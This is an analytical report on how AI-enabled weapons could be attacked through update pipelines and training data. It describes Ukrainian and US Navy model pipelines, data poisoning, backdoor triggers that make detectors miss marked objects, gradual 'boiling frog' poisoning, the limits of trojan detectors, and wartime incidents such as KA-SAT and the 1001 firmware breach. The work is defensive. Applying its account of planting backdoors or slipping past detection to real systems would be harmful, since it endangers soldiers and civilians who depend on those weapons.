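# Software updates and training data as routes for cyberattack on AI-enabled weapons

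## How an AI-enabled weapon receives its software and its training

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a vehicle or aircraft that carries one, in which a trained model does part of the sensing, navigation or targeting. A model here is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers, called weights, that a computer has worked out from examples. These examples are called training data, and they often come from the battlefield. New software, including new versions of the model, reaches the weapon through an update pipeline, which consists of the people, servers and tools that build, approve, deliver and install updates. An attacker who can alter the software or the training data may change how the weapon behaves without physical access to it.

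There is little public evidence that anyone has attacked a military AI model through its software updates or training data. As of 2025, nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI models in operational settings, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a briefing for contractors from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, that hidden triggers in models had not yet turned up outside research, but warned against taking that as a guarantee of safety. There is much more evidence about attacks on ordinary software and about what researchers can do to models in a laboratory, but neither shows that anyone has attacked a weapon.

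### From footage to aircraft

Ukraine's drone industry is unusually open about how AI models are developed and delivered to weapons. This section follows one such model, a target recogniser, which finds vehicles and people in the video from a drone's camera. Much of the information comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS, which interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers.

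Training data begins as video that drone crews record and shared systems collect. Gizmodo, citing Reuters, reported that one such system, the non-profit OCHI, centralises video from over 15,000 frontline drones and had collected more than two million hours since 2022. Anyone who flies the drone, runs the link or administers the storage can access the video at this stage. The raw video then passes to the next step, along with any record of where and when it was filmed.

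Raw video is of little use for training a recogniser until someone labels it, usually by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Ukraine's Defence Ministry lacked the staff for this, so volunteers and private firms helped. A ministry team called Avengers wrote the labelling rules, covering matters such as resolution and season, and assembled the results into what it calls a universal military dataset. Labelled footage has since become a commercial product. Hubina (2026), in *Over half a million hours of drone footage*, reported that Enabled Intelligence, a US labelling company, had added Ukrainian combat video to the library it offers to government and commercial partners. UNITED24 Media adds that the collection is already labelled. A customer who trains on it relies on the judgement and honesty of labellers they have probably never met.

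During training, the computer runs the model on a labelled frame, compares the output with the label, shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Ukrainian developers often start from an open-source vision model, so some of the weights were trained before the project began. Access to the footage is tighter during training than during labelling. Vetted companies can ask for video that matches their own drone's camera and altitude, and train inside the ministry's protected environment. A ministry official quoted by UNITED24 Media said that the companies submit their training code to the platform and do not handle the footage. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* reported that the ministry has also opened such a platform, Avengers Labs, to partner countries. Some firms instead train on video from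 their own operations or from social media, and ZIR System, which makes one of the targeting kits in the CSIS study, used open-source data.

Training produces a file of weights, which testers must then evaluate. Avengers keeps a validation set that shares nothing with the training data. For a given Russian tank, the set includes examples with other colour schemes, in camouflage, hidden in bushes and under an anti-drone net. The testers report a score, and someone accepts the model or sends it back based on that score.

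The accepted model is usually too large for the cheap chip on a small drone, so engineers compress it, for instance by rounding each weight from a 32-bit number to an 8-bit one. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) point out that attackers can target this conversion. Researchers have built models in which compression triggers the hidden behaviour, though so far only in experiments. A good score for the full-size model is therefore weak evidence about the compressed one, and it would be prudent to test the version installed on the drone.

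Packaging produces the model artefact, which consists of weights, configuration and supporting code. Ukrainian firms commonly deliver it in a module smaller than a bar of soap, containing a chip with embedded software and sometimes a camera. A drone manufacturer then fits the module to the airframe. Fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month of manual adjustment. The module maker, the drone maker and whoever later services the aircraft all have access to the artefact. Firms encrypt the onboard software to make it harder to copy from a captured drone, but this encryption does not by itself prove who supplied the software.

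Engineers keep retraining the software after it is installed, because the enemy changes its camouflage and decoys. CSIS describes how quickly this happens at Zvook, a network of acoustic sensors (not a weapon) that detects drones and missiles by sound. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then upgrades every station remotely. Frequent retraining is a military necessity, but each round gives attackers another opportunity to tamper with the software or the training data. A paper from a US defence and intelligence working group, *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Shipp, Clouse and colleagues, 2020), describes "boiling frog" attacks on models that train continuously on live data. The attacker shifts the data a little at a time, so that no single batch looks alarming. The paper's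 example is models that flag unusual activity, such as intrusions on a computer network. It is an open question whether the method would work against a target recogniser, but the exposure looks similar.

### Code, weights and data

An attacker can target an AI-enabled weapon by altering its ordinary software, its model's weights or the data used to train the model. Each needs different defences, but discussions of "AI security" often treat them as one problem.

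Ordinary software includes the autopilot, the program that reads the camera, and the libraries developers use to build and run models. Smith and Ingram recount that in late 2022 an attacker published a malicious package under the name of a genuine component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. Developers' machines installed the package, which sent user names and system files to the attacker. Model files can also carry malicious code. In early 2024, researchers found more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, that could run an attacker's code when a user loaded them. These attacks targeted computers, and Reese and colleagues note that the malicious models did not rely on hidden triggers.

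Anyone who can write to the file that holds a model's weights can edit them directly. Smith and Ingram cite an experiment in which researchers made simple changes to a face-recognition model's weights so that it failed only on particular people.

Tampering with the training data is called data poisoning: the attacker changes the examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The crude form swaps labels and makes the model generally worse, which a decent test may catch. A more dangerous use is to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is in the input. In a well-known experiment, a model recognised stop signs correctly until the sign carried a small yellow square, and then read it as a speed-limit sign. The TrojAI programme built many variations of this. Some triggers worked only in one colour, or in one part of the image, or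 on one class of object. For object detectors, the type of model closest to a target recogniser, the team made triggers that delete a detection: in one image the model finds every zebra except the one that carries the patch. The military counterpart would be a recogniser that finds every armoured vehicle except those with a certain marking. (How much data an attacker must poison for this is a matter for experiments, and the answers vary.)

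### Why tampering with a model is hard to see

A reviewer can read code line by line. If someone has added an instruction to ignore vehicles with a red triangle, a comparison with the previous version will show the new line. Programmers do hide instructions in code, and reviewers miss them, but the instructions are still in the text, where a reviewer could find them.

Model weights contain no such text. A model consists of millions of numbers or more, few of which mean much alone, and legitimate retraining can change nearly all of them at once. A reviewer comparing the new file with the old one would then find changes almost everywhere, with no clue whether any were malicious. Testing is of limited help because a backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears. The Ukrainian validation set, with its images of nets and bushes, would reveal a recogniser that handles camouflage badly, but it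 would reveal a backdoor only if one of the images happened to contain the trigger.

TrojAI spent several years on tools that examine the model itself. One approach looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast, and it worked best on small models, where the examiners had similar models for comparison, but much worse on large ones. This is mildly encouraging for drones, whose recognition models have to be small. The other main approach works backwards from the model to reconstruct the trigger. It was arguably the most successful in the programme, but it needs far more computation.

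Detectors cannot guarantee that a model is free of tampering. In one round on language models, the best detectors from four teams separated tampered from untampered models perfectly. On a set of 12 models with less reliable backdoors, however, their performance varied widely and in the worst case was roughly no better than guessing. In an earlier round on question-answering models, performance dropped only slightly. Models also learn false shortcuts from untampered data, such as associating cows with grass. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans. An attacker can exploit them too, and a detector that raises an alarm may have found one of them rather than sabotage.

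The operator is the last person who might notice a fault. Wyatt (2023), in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a fully autonomous weapon relies entirely on its manufactured parts, since no human is there to catch an error such as mistaking a civilian aircraft for a target. In early 2025, Ukrainian drone pilots generally confirmed the target before the onboard system took over the final approach. That check might stop a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle, but it does little about a vehicle that the recognition software never flags, or a fault that appears after the pilot has handed over control.

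### Eight points of attack

In the DARPA briefing's diagram, sensors feed a data pipeline, which ingests, stores and curates the data used to train a model. After the model is evaluated and packaged, a "model sender" and "model receiver" pass it to the software that runs it. Bastian numbered eight places where an attacker could intervene.

| Point | Attack | Does it alter the software, weights or training data? |
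|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manipulate the environment to poison training data | Yes, the training data |
| 2 | Manipulate the sensors directly | No, unless the recordings later serve for training |
| 3 | Corrupt the feed from sensor to database | Yes, the training data |
| 4 | Enter the database and poison the data | Yes, the training data |
| 5 | Manipulate the model directly | Yes, the weights |
| 6 | Degrade the feed to the model in use | No |
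| 7 | Probe the model to extract information or recreate training data | No, this is theft |
| 8 | Present a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | No, though a trigger needs an earlier attack to have planted the backdoor |

Camouflage or a printed patch can mislead a finished model, but this is a different problem because neither changes the software, the weights or the training data.

Point 1 deserves more attention than it usually gets because it requires no access to a computer. Both armies in Ukraine use inflatable tanks and fake artillery to fool each other's operators. If a labeller mistakes one for the real thing, the error enters the training set, whether or not the enemy intended it. Disconnecting the system from the internet does not prevent this, and Wyatt makes the broader point that isolated systems remain vulnerable to poisoned data. Points 3 and 4 are closer to conventional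 hacking. Someone who can write to the database can change the labels without altering the images, which may be harder for a person skimming the images to spot.

None of the eight points on the list names the ordinary software around the model or the update channel itself. This is probably because SABER, DARPA's programme to attack AI-enabled vehicles and drones in tests, excludes conventional cyberattacks with conventional effects. That limit is sensible for a research programme but unsuitable for the owner of a drone fleet, because a malicious update can ground the aircraft even when the model on board works correctly.

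### Hashes, signatures and keys

The standard protection for files in transit relies partly on a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. A file with a hundred million weights has a hash of the same length, and changing one weight changes the hash just as thoroughly.

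A hash alone may not protect the file, because an attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace the published hash too. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The developer keeps one secret and gives the other, the public key, to everyone, including the drone. The following example uses RSA, a widely used scheme, with numbers much smaller than real ones. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the hash of the model file is 4.

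- To sign, the developer raises 4 to the power 7 and takes the remainder after division by 33. The result, 16, is the signature.
- To check, the drone raises 16 to the power 3 and again takes the remainder after division by 33. It gets 4, which matches the hash that it has calculated from the file.

If someone alters the file and its hash becomes 5, the numbers do not match and the drone does not install it. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from the public one.

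Smith and Ingram recommend checksums (hashes) or signatures for any model that comes from outside. This is sound advice, but it protects the model only after someone signs it. A developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will still sign it, and every drone will accept it. The defender needs provenance to counter attacks at points 1, 3 and 4, meaning a checkable record of where the data came from and what people did to it. Shipp and colleagues called for this in 2020, for the labels as well as the data. Provenance takes much more work than signing a file, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet outside datasets and models.

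### Who the attackers might be

In most of this literature, the attacker is a hostile state, which can stage scenes for the cameras, interfere with data links and break into servers, and has time to wait. Saltini (2024), in *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, thought it likely that adversaries were already working to exploit weaknesses in military models. This was a judgement about their motive and capacity, and she cited no incident. She also argued that such attacks need less expertise than building the systems does, which would put them within reach of poorer states and armed groups. By 2026, Reese and colleagues were describing attackers who use AI to automate and scale up sophisticated attacks, but they did not measure how much skill this saves. Attackers need access as well as skill. Smith and Ingram find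 cyberattacks on AI systems more practical than the mathematical attacks that dominate academic journals, but they assume the attacker already has access, and getting access to a military network may well be the hard part.

An insider, such as a labeller, an engineer on the training platform or a technician who loads modules, has access from the start. The nearest public case is civilian. Reuters, citing a Chinese news source, reported that an intern at the technology company ByteDance had allegedly sabotaged model training by changing code, but details are scarce. Most of the other insider cases in the TrojAI report concern theft, which shows that employees could reach the material but not that they tampered with it. The report describes defences such as computing environments that operators wipe and rebuild often, so that unauthorised changes do not survive, and permissions that limit each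 person to the systems their job requires.

Intruders can compromise an honest subcontractor's systems, and labelling firms and cloud hosts are natural targets. The security company Wiz found flaws in AI services from SAP and Hugging Face that let its researchers reach other customers' private models. The Hugging Face flaws could also have let an attacker alter those models. The researchers were testing defences, and neither case involved a weapon. But a defence ministry that rents computing from a shared provider takes on some of the same risk, and may have no way of seeing it.

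The remaining possible attacker is the supplier itself, which may act for its own reasons or on a government's orders. TrojAI's working assumption was that a third party trains the model and the buyer has to decide whether to trust it. Checking the signature doesn't help, because the supplier's signature will be genuine. The buyer can run detectors, which miss some backdoors, or retrain the model to weaken any backdoor. Retraining reduces accuracy somewhat even if the model was clean, and nobody can yet be certain afterward that no backdoor remains.

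## Attacks on update servers in wartime: the 1001 drone firmware and the KA-SAT modems

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, attackers have several times targeted the servers that send software and commands to drones and to communications equipment that soldiers use. The publicly known cases all involve ordinary software, and nobody has reported a change to a trained model. They are still relevant to AI-enabled weapons because a trained model would be sent through the same kind of server, and they give some idea of what an army loses when it can no longer trust that server.

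### The 1001 firmware

Both armies widely use the Mavic 3, a small civilian quadcopter made by the Chinese company DJI. In July 2023 a volunteer group, Russian Hackers for the Front, opened a Telegram channel. Within weeks the group released "1001", a modified version of the drone's firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. Oleg Shakirov's *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* reports that the firmware turns off Drone ID, a signal that reveals the aircraft to detection equipment, and removes no-fly zones and the limits on height and distance. It also lets the drone fly without GPS, so that false satellite signals cannot mislead it. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* adds that the firmware allows high-capacity batteries. None of these changes involves a trained model, and the public accounts do not show that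 the modified drones were AI-enabled.

An operator takes the drone to a service centre, where staff install the 1001 firmware from a laptop, or "terminal", that the group has supplied and configured. The terminals get new versions from the group's remote servers, and the group does not offer the firmware for download. Shakirov thinks the volunteers chose this arrangement to keep the firmware away from civilians and Ukrainians, although copies have reportedly leaked. The arrangement also made hundreds of service centres depend on the same servers.

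In July 2025 intruders broke into those servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and then shut the servers down. The developers told the centres to disconnect their terminals until further notice. This was sensible, because the false message showed that the intruders could reach the terminals, and the developers could not know at first what else they had sent or whether they still had access.

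The intruders might have done much more harm, because anyone who controls the source of the firmware may be able to substitute an altered version, which the service centres would then install on each drone. The developers first called the risk of a backdoor "extremely low", and Shakirov writes that they later verified that the firmware installed in the week before the attack had not been changed.

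That is reassuring, but it is the developers' own finding, and they had good reason to calm their users. Such a check usually compares each file's hash with that of a trusted copy, which helps only if the intruders could not reach that copy. The one-week window would also miss a change by someone who had got in earlier. If the developers had signed each version on a separate machine, and each terminal had checked the signature before installing anything, the centres could have kept using the last good version with much less worry.

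### How many drones the outage delayed

Estimates of the operation's size rely on the group's own figures. In August 2024 the group claimed more than 400 service centres and more than 90,000 modified drones. DroneXL reported that the analyst Samuel Bendett doubted these numbers and that nobody could verify them independently. The claimed total then rose to 100,000 drones on 16 August 2024, 200,000 on 2 March 2025 and 250,000 at the end of May.

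Shakirov calculated from these totals that the second hundred thousand drones took about 200 days, or roughly 500 a day, and that the next fifty thousand implies about 560 a day. At those rates, each of the 400 centres would have handled one or two drones a day, which he considers believable. His argument shows only that the centres could have handled this many drones. The group's claims also imply that its pace doubled, since it averaged 7,500 drones a month, or about 250 a day, in its first year.

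On these figures, Shakirov estimated that the outage could hold up 500 to 560 drones for each day it lasted, or 3,500 to 3,900 over a week. These drones were delayed, not lost, and he points out that 1001 was not the only way to modify a DJI drone. Neither his account nor The Record's suggests that drones already running the firmware stopped flying. It is unclear how long the centres waited. The Record's *Ukraine-aligned hackers claim cyberattack on major Russian drone supplier* (2025), published later that month, mentions only that the breach had "briefly" disabled systems. The attack therefore probably had a real but modest military effect, which nobody has measured at the front.

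No one had claimed responsibility when Shakirov wrote. He thought Ukrainian military intelligence was a reasonable guess, partly because it had claimed a similar attack before.

### The COS Project attack of February 2024

The earlier target was COS Project, another Russian volunteer effort, which makes custom firmware for drone controllers and monitors. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Rashists Suffer ― a Large-Scale Failure of Drone Control Software* (2024), a statement of 8 February, claims that the agency stopped the servers of a Russian project that replaces the firmware on DJI drones. According to the agency, those servers also ran a friend-or-foe check, so when they went down, all the software counted as "foreign" and denied its Russian users access.

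The agency called its information preliminary and wrote that operators could "probably" no longer control drones from their remotes and were switching to manual control. Kyiv Post went further, reporting that the Russian military had lost access to its drones. The screenshots in Ukrainska Pravda's *Cyber-attack by Ukrainian Defence Intelligence* (2024) show error messages and refused connections, as one would expect from a server outage, but they do not show that any drone was unable to fly.

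Shakirov is more cautious. He writes that users could not update their controllers through the COS Project servers, apparently because of a denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send so many requests that a server cannot answer genuine ones. He adds that it is unclear whether the attackers also used other means. The IT Army of Ukraine, a volunteer hacking group, claimed credit as well.

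The two accounts imply very different levels of harm. If the control software needed permission from a server before each use, an outage could ground working drones, but if the server only supplied updates, crews could keep using the software they had. The evidence for the second account seems stronger. Either way, an attacker can flood a server from outside without access to the firmware, so the COS Project attack was much less intrusive than the one on 1001.

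Other attacks on the drone industry have targeted manufacturers' own systems. In July 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence and two volunteer groups claimed to have destroyed terabytes of data at Gaskar Group, a Russian drone maker. The company admitted only to an attempted attack and said it was operating normally. The public claims cover design files, accounting and production, but not updates to drones already in service.

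### How attackers disabled the KA-SAT modems

The attack on the KA-SAT network on 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, had much wider effects. The attackers used the network's own controls. The KA-SAT satellite provides broadband across Europe and parts of the Middle East. Viasat, an American company, owned the network, and Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, ran the affected part for Viasat.

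Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes how the intruder got in through a badly configured VPN appliance, a device that lets staff log in to a network remotely, and reached the trusted management segment, the part from which operators control equipment. The intruder then moved to the systems that ran the network and sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote key data in the modems' flash memory, where a device keeps its software while the power is off, so the modems could no longer connect.

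Viasat first saw a large volume of malicious traffic from modems in Ukraine at about 03:02 UTC. Over some 45 minutes starting at about 04:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network. Most of the active modems in Ukraine on that part of the network went down.

Officials from Viasat and the US National Security Agency (NSA) gave more details in August 2023 at Black Hat, a security conference. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reported that the attack disabled 40,000 to 45,000 of the network's 110,000 to 120,000 modems. The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes, so that disconnected modems could not reconnect. The flooding targeted particular terminals and continued for several weeks.

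It is less clear whether the attackers also used the update system. In March 2022, while the investigation was still under way, Viasat wrote that it had no evidence that anyone had tampered with the modem software or used the normal update process. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, which covers the 2023 talk, reports that the attackers reached a server that delivered software updates and used it to send the wiper, a program that erases data. The two accounts could both be true if the attackers used an update server to deliver the wiper but left the genuine firmware files and the routine update process alone, though this is only a guess.

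Kerttunen, Schuck and Hemmelskamp (2023), in a case study for EuRepoC, a European database of cyber incidents, blame weak protection inside the trusted network and in the modems. The attackers probably started the wiper using the modems' built-in function for running code sent to them remotely. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's head of information security, admitted in 2023 that better "hygiene" could probably have prevented the simpler part of the attack. He still did not know how the attackers had first gained access. They had not used a default password or a previously unknown software flaw, and the company had considered whether an insider was involved.

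Viasat repaired some modems with over-the-air updates, but the rest needed physical work. The company wrote that a factory reset could restore them, while Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, told Reuters that the modems were "down and down hard" and had to go back to the factory (*Russia downed satellite internet in Ukraine*, Gulf Today, 2022). By the end of March, Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements to distributors. Workshop repairs would come too late for a military unit that needed a connection the same morning.

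### What the KA-SAT attack did to Ukraine's forces

On 10 May 2022 the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and other governments blamed Russia for the KA-SAT attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that Russian military intelligence was almost certainly responsible. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) described the apparent aim as disrupting Ukrainian communications on the day of the invasion. The Polish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MFA statement condemning Russia for its cyberattacks against Ukraine* (2022) named the Ukrainian armed forces among the targets.

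The civilian damage is well documented. Tens of thousands of broadband customers outside Ukraine lost service. In Germany, the turbine maker Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, which kept producing power. Colaluca later said Viasat had not known that a large wind farm depended on the network. Viasat sold through distributors and often had no direct contact with the people using its modems.

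The same gap may explain an apparent contradiction. Viasat wrote that the attack had not affected the government customers it managed directly, but contracts Reuters reviewed show that KA-SAT had provided internet access to Ukrainian military and police units. These units may have been using the consumer-oriented service, in which case nothing separated their modems from those in private homes.

Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told reporters in March 2022 that the attack had caused "a really huge loss in communications in the very beginning of war". In an interview for Zero Day's *Viasat Hack "Did Not" Have Huge Impact on Ukrainian Military Communications*, he rejected the conclusion, which many people had drawn from this remark, that the army had been badly hit. He said that the forces relied mainly on landlines and had lost a backup. He acknowledged serious damage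 to satellite communications but said that the forces had continued to coordinate.

Critics replied that landlines do not reach soldiers at the front, so units whose radios the Russians were jamming would have needed the satellite link. Someone who had worked with the Ukrainian military answered that the military had too little Viasat equipment for the loss to matter much, and that mobile phone networks had stayed up. According to a Carnegie Endowment study, it is plausible but unconfirmed that the attack worsened front-line communications. Kerttunen and colleagues conclude that the military effect was limited and note that Ukraine restored satellite and internet connections within two days.

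The case for a limited effect seems better supported, although it depends heavily on an official who had reasons in wartime not to reveal a weakness. Some front-line units may have been badly affected without any public record of it. None of these accounts identifies a weapon that failed, AI-enabled or not.

### False updates at drone makers

Digital signatures on firmware are most useful against an attacker who tries to replace the update. The intruders in the 1001 case may have been able to do this, but the developers found no sign that they did. Signatures would not have kept the COS Project servers running, because flooding a server does not require a forged file. They also would not have stopped the commands sent to the KA-SAT modems, which the modems were already set up to accept. Viasat needed tighter control over who could issue such commands and to how many modems at once, and a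 second person's approval for any command that erases memory.

In late October 2026 the German company Quantum Systems discovered that intruders had entered its network. According to TechRadar's *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones*, which draws on Der Spiegel, they placed malicious code on an internal server, disguised as an update to QBase. QBase plans flights for the Vector, a reconnaissance drone used by Ukraine and by the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces. The false update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers but did not reach the drones.

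A simple check seems to have caught the attack. Rzeczpospolita's *Producent dronów dla armii Niemiec i Ukrainy zaatakowany. Flota dronów uziemiona*, also following Der Spiegel, reported that inspectors noticed an update nobody had scheduled. That is a good reason to keep a release calendar and have someone check deliveries against it. The check would probably not catch malicious code inside an expected release, which is how attackers reached SolarWinds' customers in 2020. The Polish article also recalls a false update to Ukrainian accounting software that was not noticed in time in 2017 and infected computers in at least 65 countries.

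The Bundeswehr reportedly grounded all its Quantum Systems drones temporarily. The German defence ministry declined to comment, according to UA.News' *Quantum Systems reports cyberattack in Germany* (2026). Babel's *У Німеччині хакери атакували компанію Quantum Systems, дрони якої використовують українські військові*, citing the Financial Times, reported that the attack also kept the company out of a military exercise, and that any effect on its work in Ukraine was unknown. Quantum Systems said users faced no risk and the fleet was operational. TecnoAndroid's *Quantum Systems, attacco hacker ai droni tedeschi tramite QBase* notes that it is unclear how many customers installed the update. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

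This is the closest public case to an attack on an AI-enabled weapon through a software update, but the Vector is a reconnaissance aircraft, and the false update was for software on the ground. Quantum Systems does use AI in some of its drones. Wirtualna Polska's *Ukraińskie drony nagle zaczęły spadać na ziemię. Niemcy rozwiązali zagadkę* described how the company added AI-based piloting software after Russian jamming made its aircraft crash in Ukraine. There is no public evidence that the attackers altered that software or any AI model.

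An attack in July 2026 on CubePilot, an Australian maker of drone autopilots, left more doubt about whether the software itself was safe. According to SC Media's *CubePilot hit by DNS hijacking attack, warns of potential credential theft* (2026), the attacker took over the settings that direct internet users to the company's servers. The attacker also obtained certificates for CubePilot's web addresses, so a visitor's browser could have treated a false site as genuine. CubePilot regained control the same day, but told customers not to install firmware downloaded on 24 or 25 July until it had finished its checks. It considered earlier downloads safe.

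TecnoAndroid notes that nobody has confirmed that the attacker distributed malicious firmware. CubePilot's products go into drones for farming and surveying as well as defence, and the reports do not connect the incident to any particular weapon. If an autopilot checks its firmware's signature, an attacker needs more than control of the download site to get a false version installed.

### Denial of updates as a military effect

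In the 1001, Quantum Systems and CubePilot cases, the defenders' precautions caused part of the disruption. The Russian developers told service centres to disconnect their terminals, the Bundeswehr reportedly grounded aircraft that the malicious code had never reached, and CubePilot asked its customers to wait. All three precautions were reasonable given what people knew at the time, but they suggest that an attacker can temporarily take drones out of use by making the owner doubt the software, even if the attempt to alter it fails.

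The disruption depends on how quickly the owner can find out which installed files are safe. CubePilot was able to give its customers a date before which it considered downloads safe, so they could fall back on copies downloaded earlier. An owner who keeps an independent record of every approved file can compare installed copies with it and clear unaffected aircraft within hours. Without such a record, the owner may have to ground every aircraft while investigators work out when the intruders got in.

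An AI-enabled weapon that can run without contacting a server would usually keep working at first if its updates stopped, but its model would become less useful as the enemy changed its equipment and camouflage. If an attacker blocked an upgrade to Zvook, the Ukrainian acoustic network, for a week, its stations would spend that week using a model not trained on the sound of the newest drone. The delay would matter much less for a model whose targets rarely change. No public case has yet shown how much such a delay would harm an army.

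## Training data from the field: US Navy mine-hunting vehicles and Ukraine's battlefield footage

The US Navy and Ukraine's Defence Ministry have both built systems that send field recordings to the people who train models. There is no public evidence that anyone has poisoned either system's data. But both collect recordings of things the enemy made, placed or flew, so the enemy already has some influence over what the models learn.

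### Project AMMO

The US Navy uses uncrewed underwater vehicles to look for mines. A model scans images of the seabed, usually from sonar, and marks objects that could be explosives. A vehicle that only searches is not an AI-enabled weapon, but a missed mine can sink a ship, and an armed vehicle would need the same kind of retraining.

These models adapt poorly to new places. The seabed of the Red Sea looks different from that off Hawaii, according to Alex Campbell of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, who was quoted by Latent AI, one of the project's suppliers. Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, describes a similar problem near the coast, where marine life and clutter confuse models built for uniform seabeds.

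In 2022 the Navy and DIU started Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations) to retrain the models faster. DIU considered 30 commercial proposals, according to Domino Data Lab's *What the Navy AI and data strategy asks of defense programs*. ExecutiveBiz names the five winners of prototype agreements that autumn: Arize AI, Domino Data Lab, Fiddler AI, Latent AI and Weights & Biases. Verdict (2024) reported that each supplied one part of the pipeline.

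A vehicle surveys the seabed, and its recordings go back to the developers. Monitoring software, which Fiddler and Arize both sell, helps them see where the vehicle's model performs badly, and they retrain it with new examples. Domino Data Lab provides the platform for this, and AWS's *Unlocking the future of underwater defense* (2025) describes the pipeline as running on GovCloud, Amazon's computing service for US government customers. Weights & Biases sells software that records each training run. Latent AI's product then fits the model to the small computer on the vehicle, and the operators receive the new version. An official quoted by Domino said the Navy ran this cycle at an exercise in autumn 2023, from collecting sensor data to returning updated models to operators.

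Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports a 97 percent cut in update time, from six months to a few days. Domino reports that retraining fell from 12 months to 6 days and deployment to the vehicles from 6 months to 6 days. The 97 percent matches the deployment figure, since six days is about 3 percent of six months. If deployment starts only when retraining ends, the two steps together would take about 12 days.

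All of these numbers seem to come from the Navy, DIU or the suppliers, who have an interest in the project's success. They also measure speed, not whether the new models find more mines. The Pentagon was evidently satisfied, since it gave Domino and its partners a further award to continue the work, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025).

Five suppliers give an attacker more organisations to compromise. But a good record of training runs would let an investigator find every model trained on a suspect recording. Without that record, it is very hard to work out afterwards which models used the recording.

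### Ukraine's Dataroom and Avengers Labs

Ukraine has to supply data to a whole industry. In January 2026 it opened the Brave1 Dataroom, which is named after the government's defence technology cluster and runs on software from the American company Palantir. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom* describes the initial contents as visual and thermal images of aerial targets, including the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Service members collected the images, and developers use them to train and test models that detect and classify these drones, and models that steer an interceptor towards them.

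The collection covers different weather conditions, times of day and sensor types, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Odessa Journal reported that the companies using the Dataroom were working on 80 models.

Only Ukrainian defence developers may apply to the Dataroom, and they must first pass a security check, which razomua.media's *Brave1 Dataroom* describes as multi-level. The article also mentions a channel for sharing tested algorithms with foreign partners. Foreign companies can instead train their own models on the millions of labelled combat frames in Avengers Labs.

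Most of the controls Ukraine has described are meant to stop secrets from leaking. Concerns about Palantir have also focused on leaks. *Palantir and Ukraine's Brave1 have built a new AI "Dataroom"* (Lunden, 2026) reports that Switzerland's armed forces stopped using the company's software after an internal audit found that data could leak to the US government. Palantir denies this, and told Lunden that only people with the necessary clearance could enter the Dataroom.

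These are reasonable worries, but vetting the people who use a dataset does little to show that the dataset is sound, since even a loyal company can train on a mislabelled image. Sharing also means that one corrupted collection could affect dozens of models. But the ministry can check a shared collection once, and probably better than 100 small companies would check their own.

### Where the enemy can influence the data

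A training-data interface is any point where data enters the set used to train or retrain a model. The table lists the interfaces that these two kinds of system have, or may have, and shows whether an adversary could influence each one without breaking into a computer.

| Interface | Project AMMO | Ukrainian footage | Influence without a break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Vehicles record a seabed where the enemy may have laid mines and decoys | Crews film Russian drones, vehicles and troops | Yes, by changing what the sensors record |
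| Transfer | Recordings travel from the vehicle to the training platform | Footage travels from units to shared systems | Only slightly: jamming can block footage but cannot rewrite it |
| Storage | Government cloud | Ministry platforms | No, unless an insider helps |
| Labelling | People mark which objects are mines | Ministry staff, volunteers and private firms label frames | Yes, by deceiving or recruiting a labeller |
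| Commercial or public data | Any outside data or ready-made model that developers add | Open-source models and, at some firms, social media video | Yes, by publishing or selling altered material |
| Operator feedback | Operators' corrections of false alarms and missed mines | Crews' reports of what they saw and hit | Yes, by deceiving the operators |

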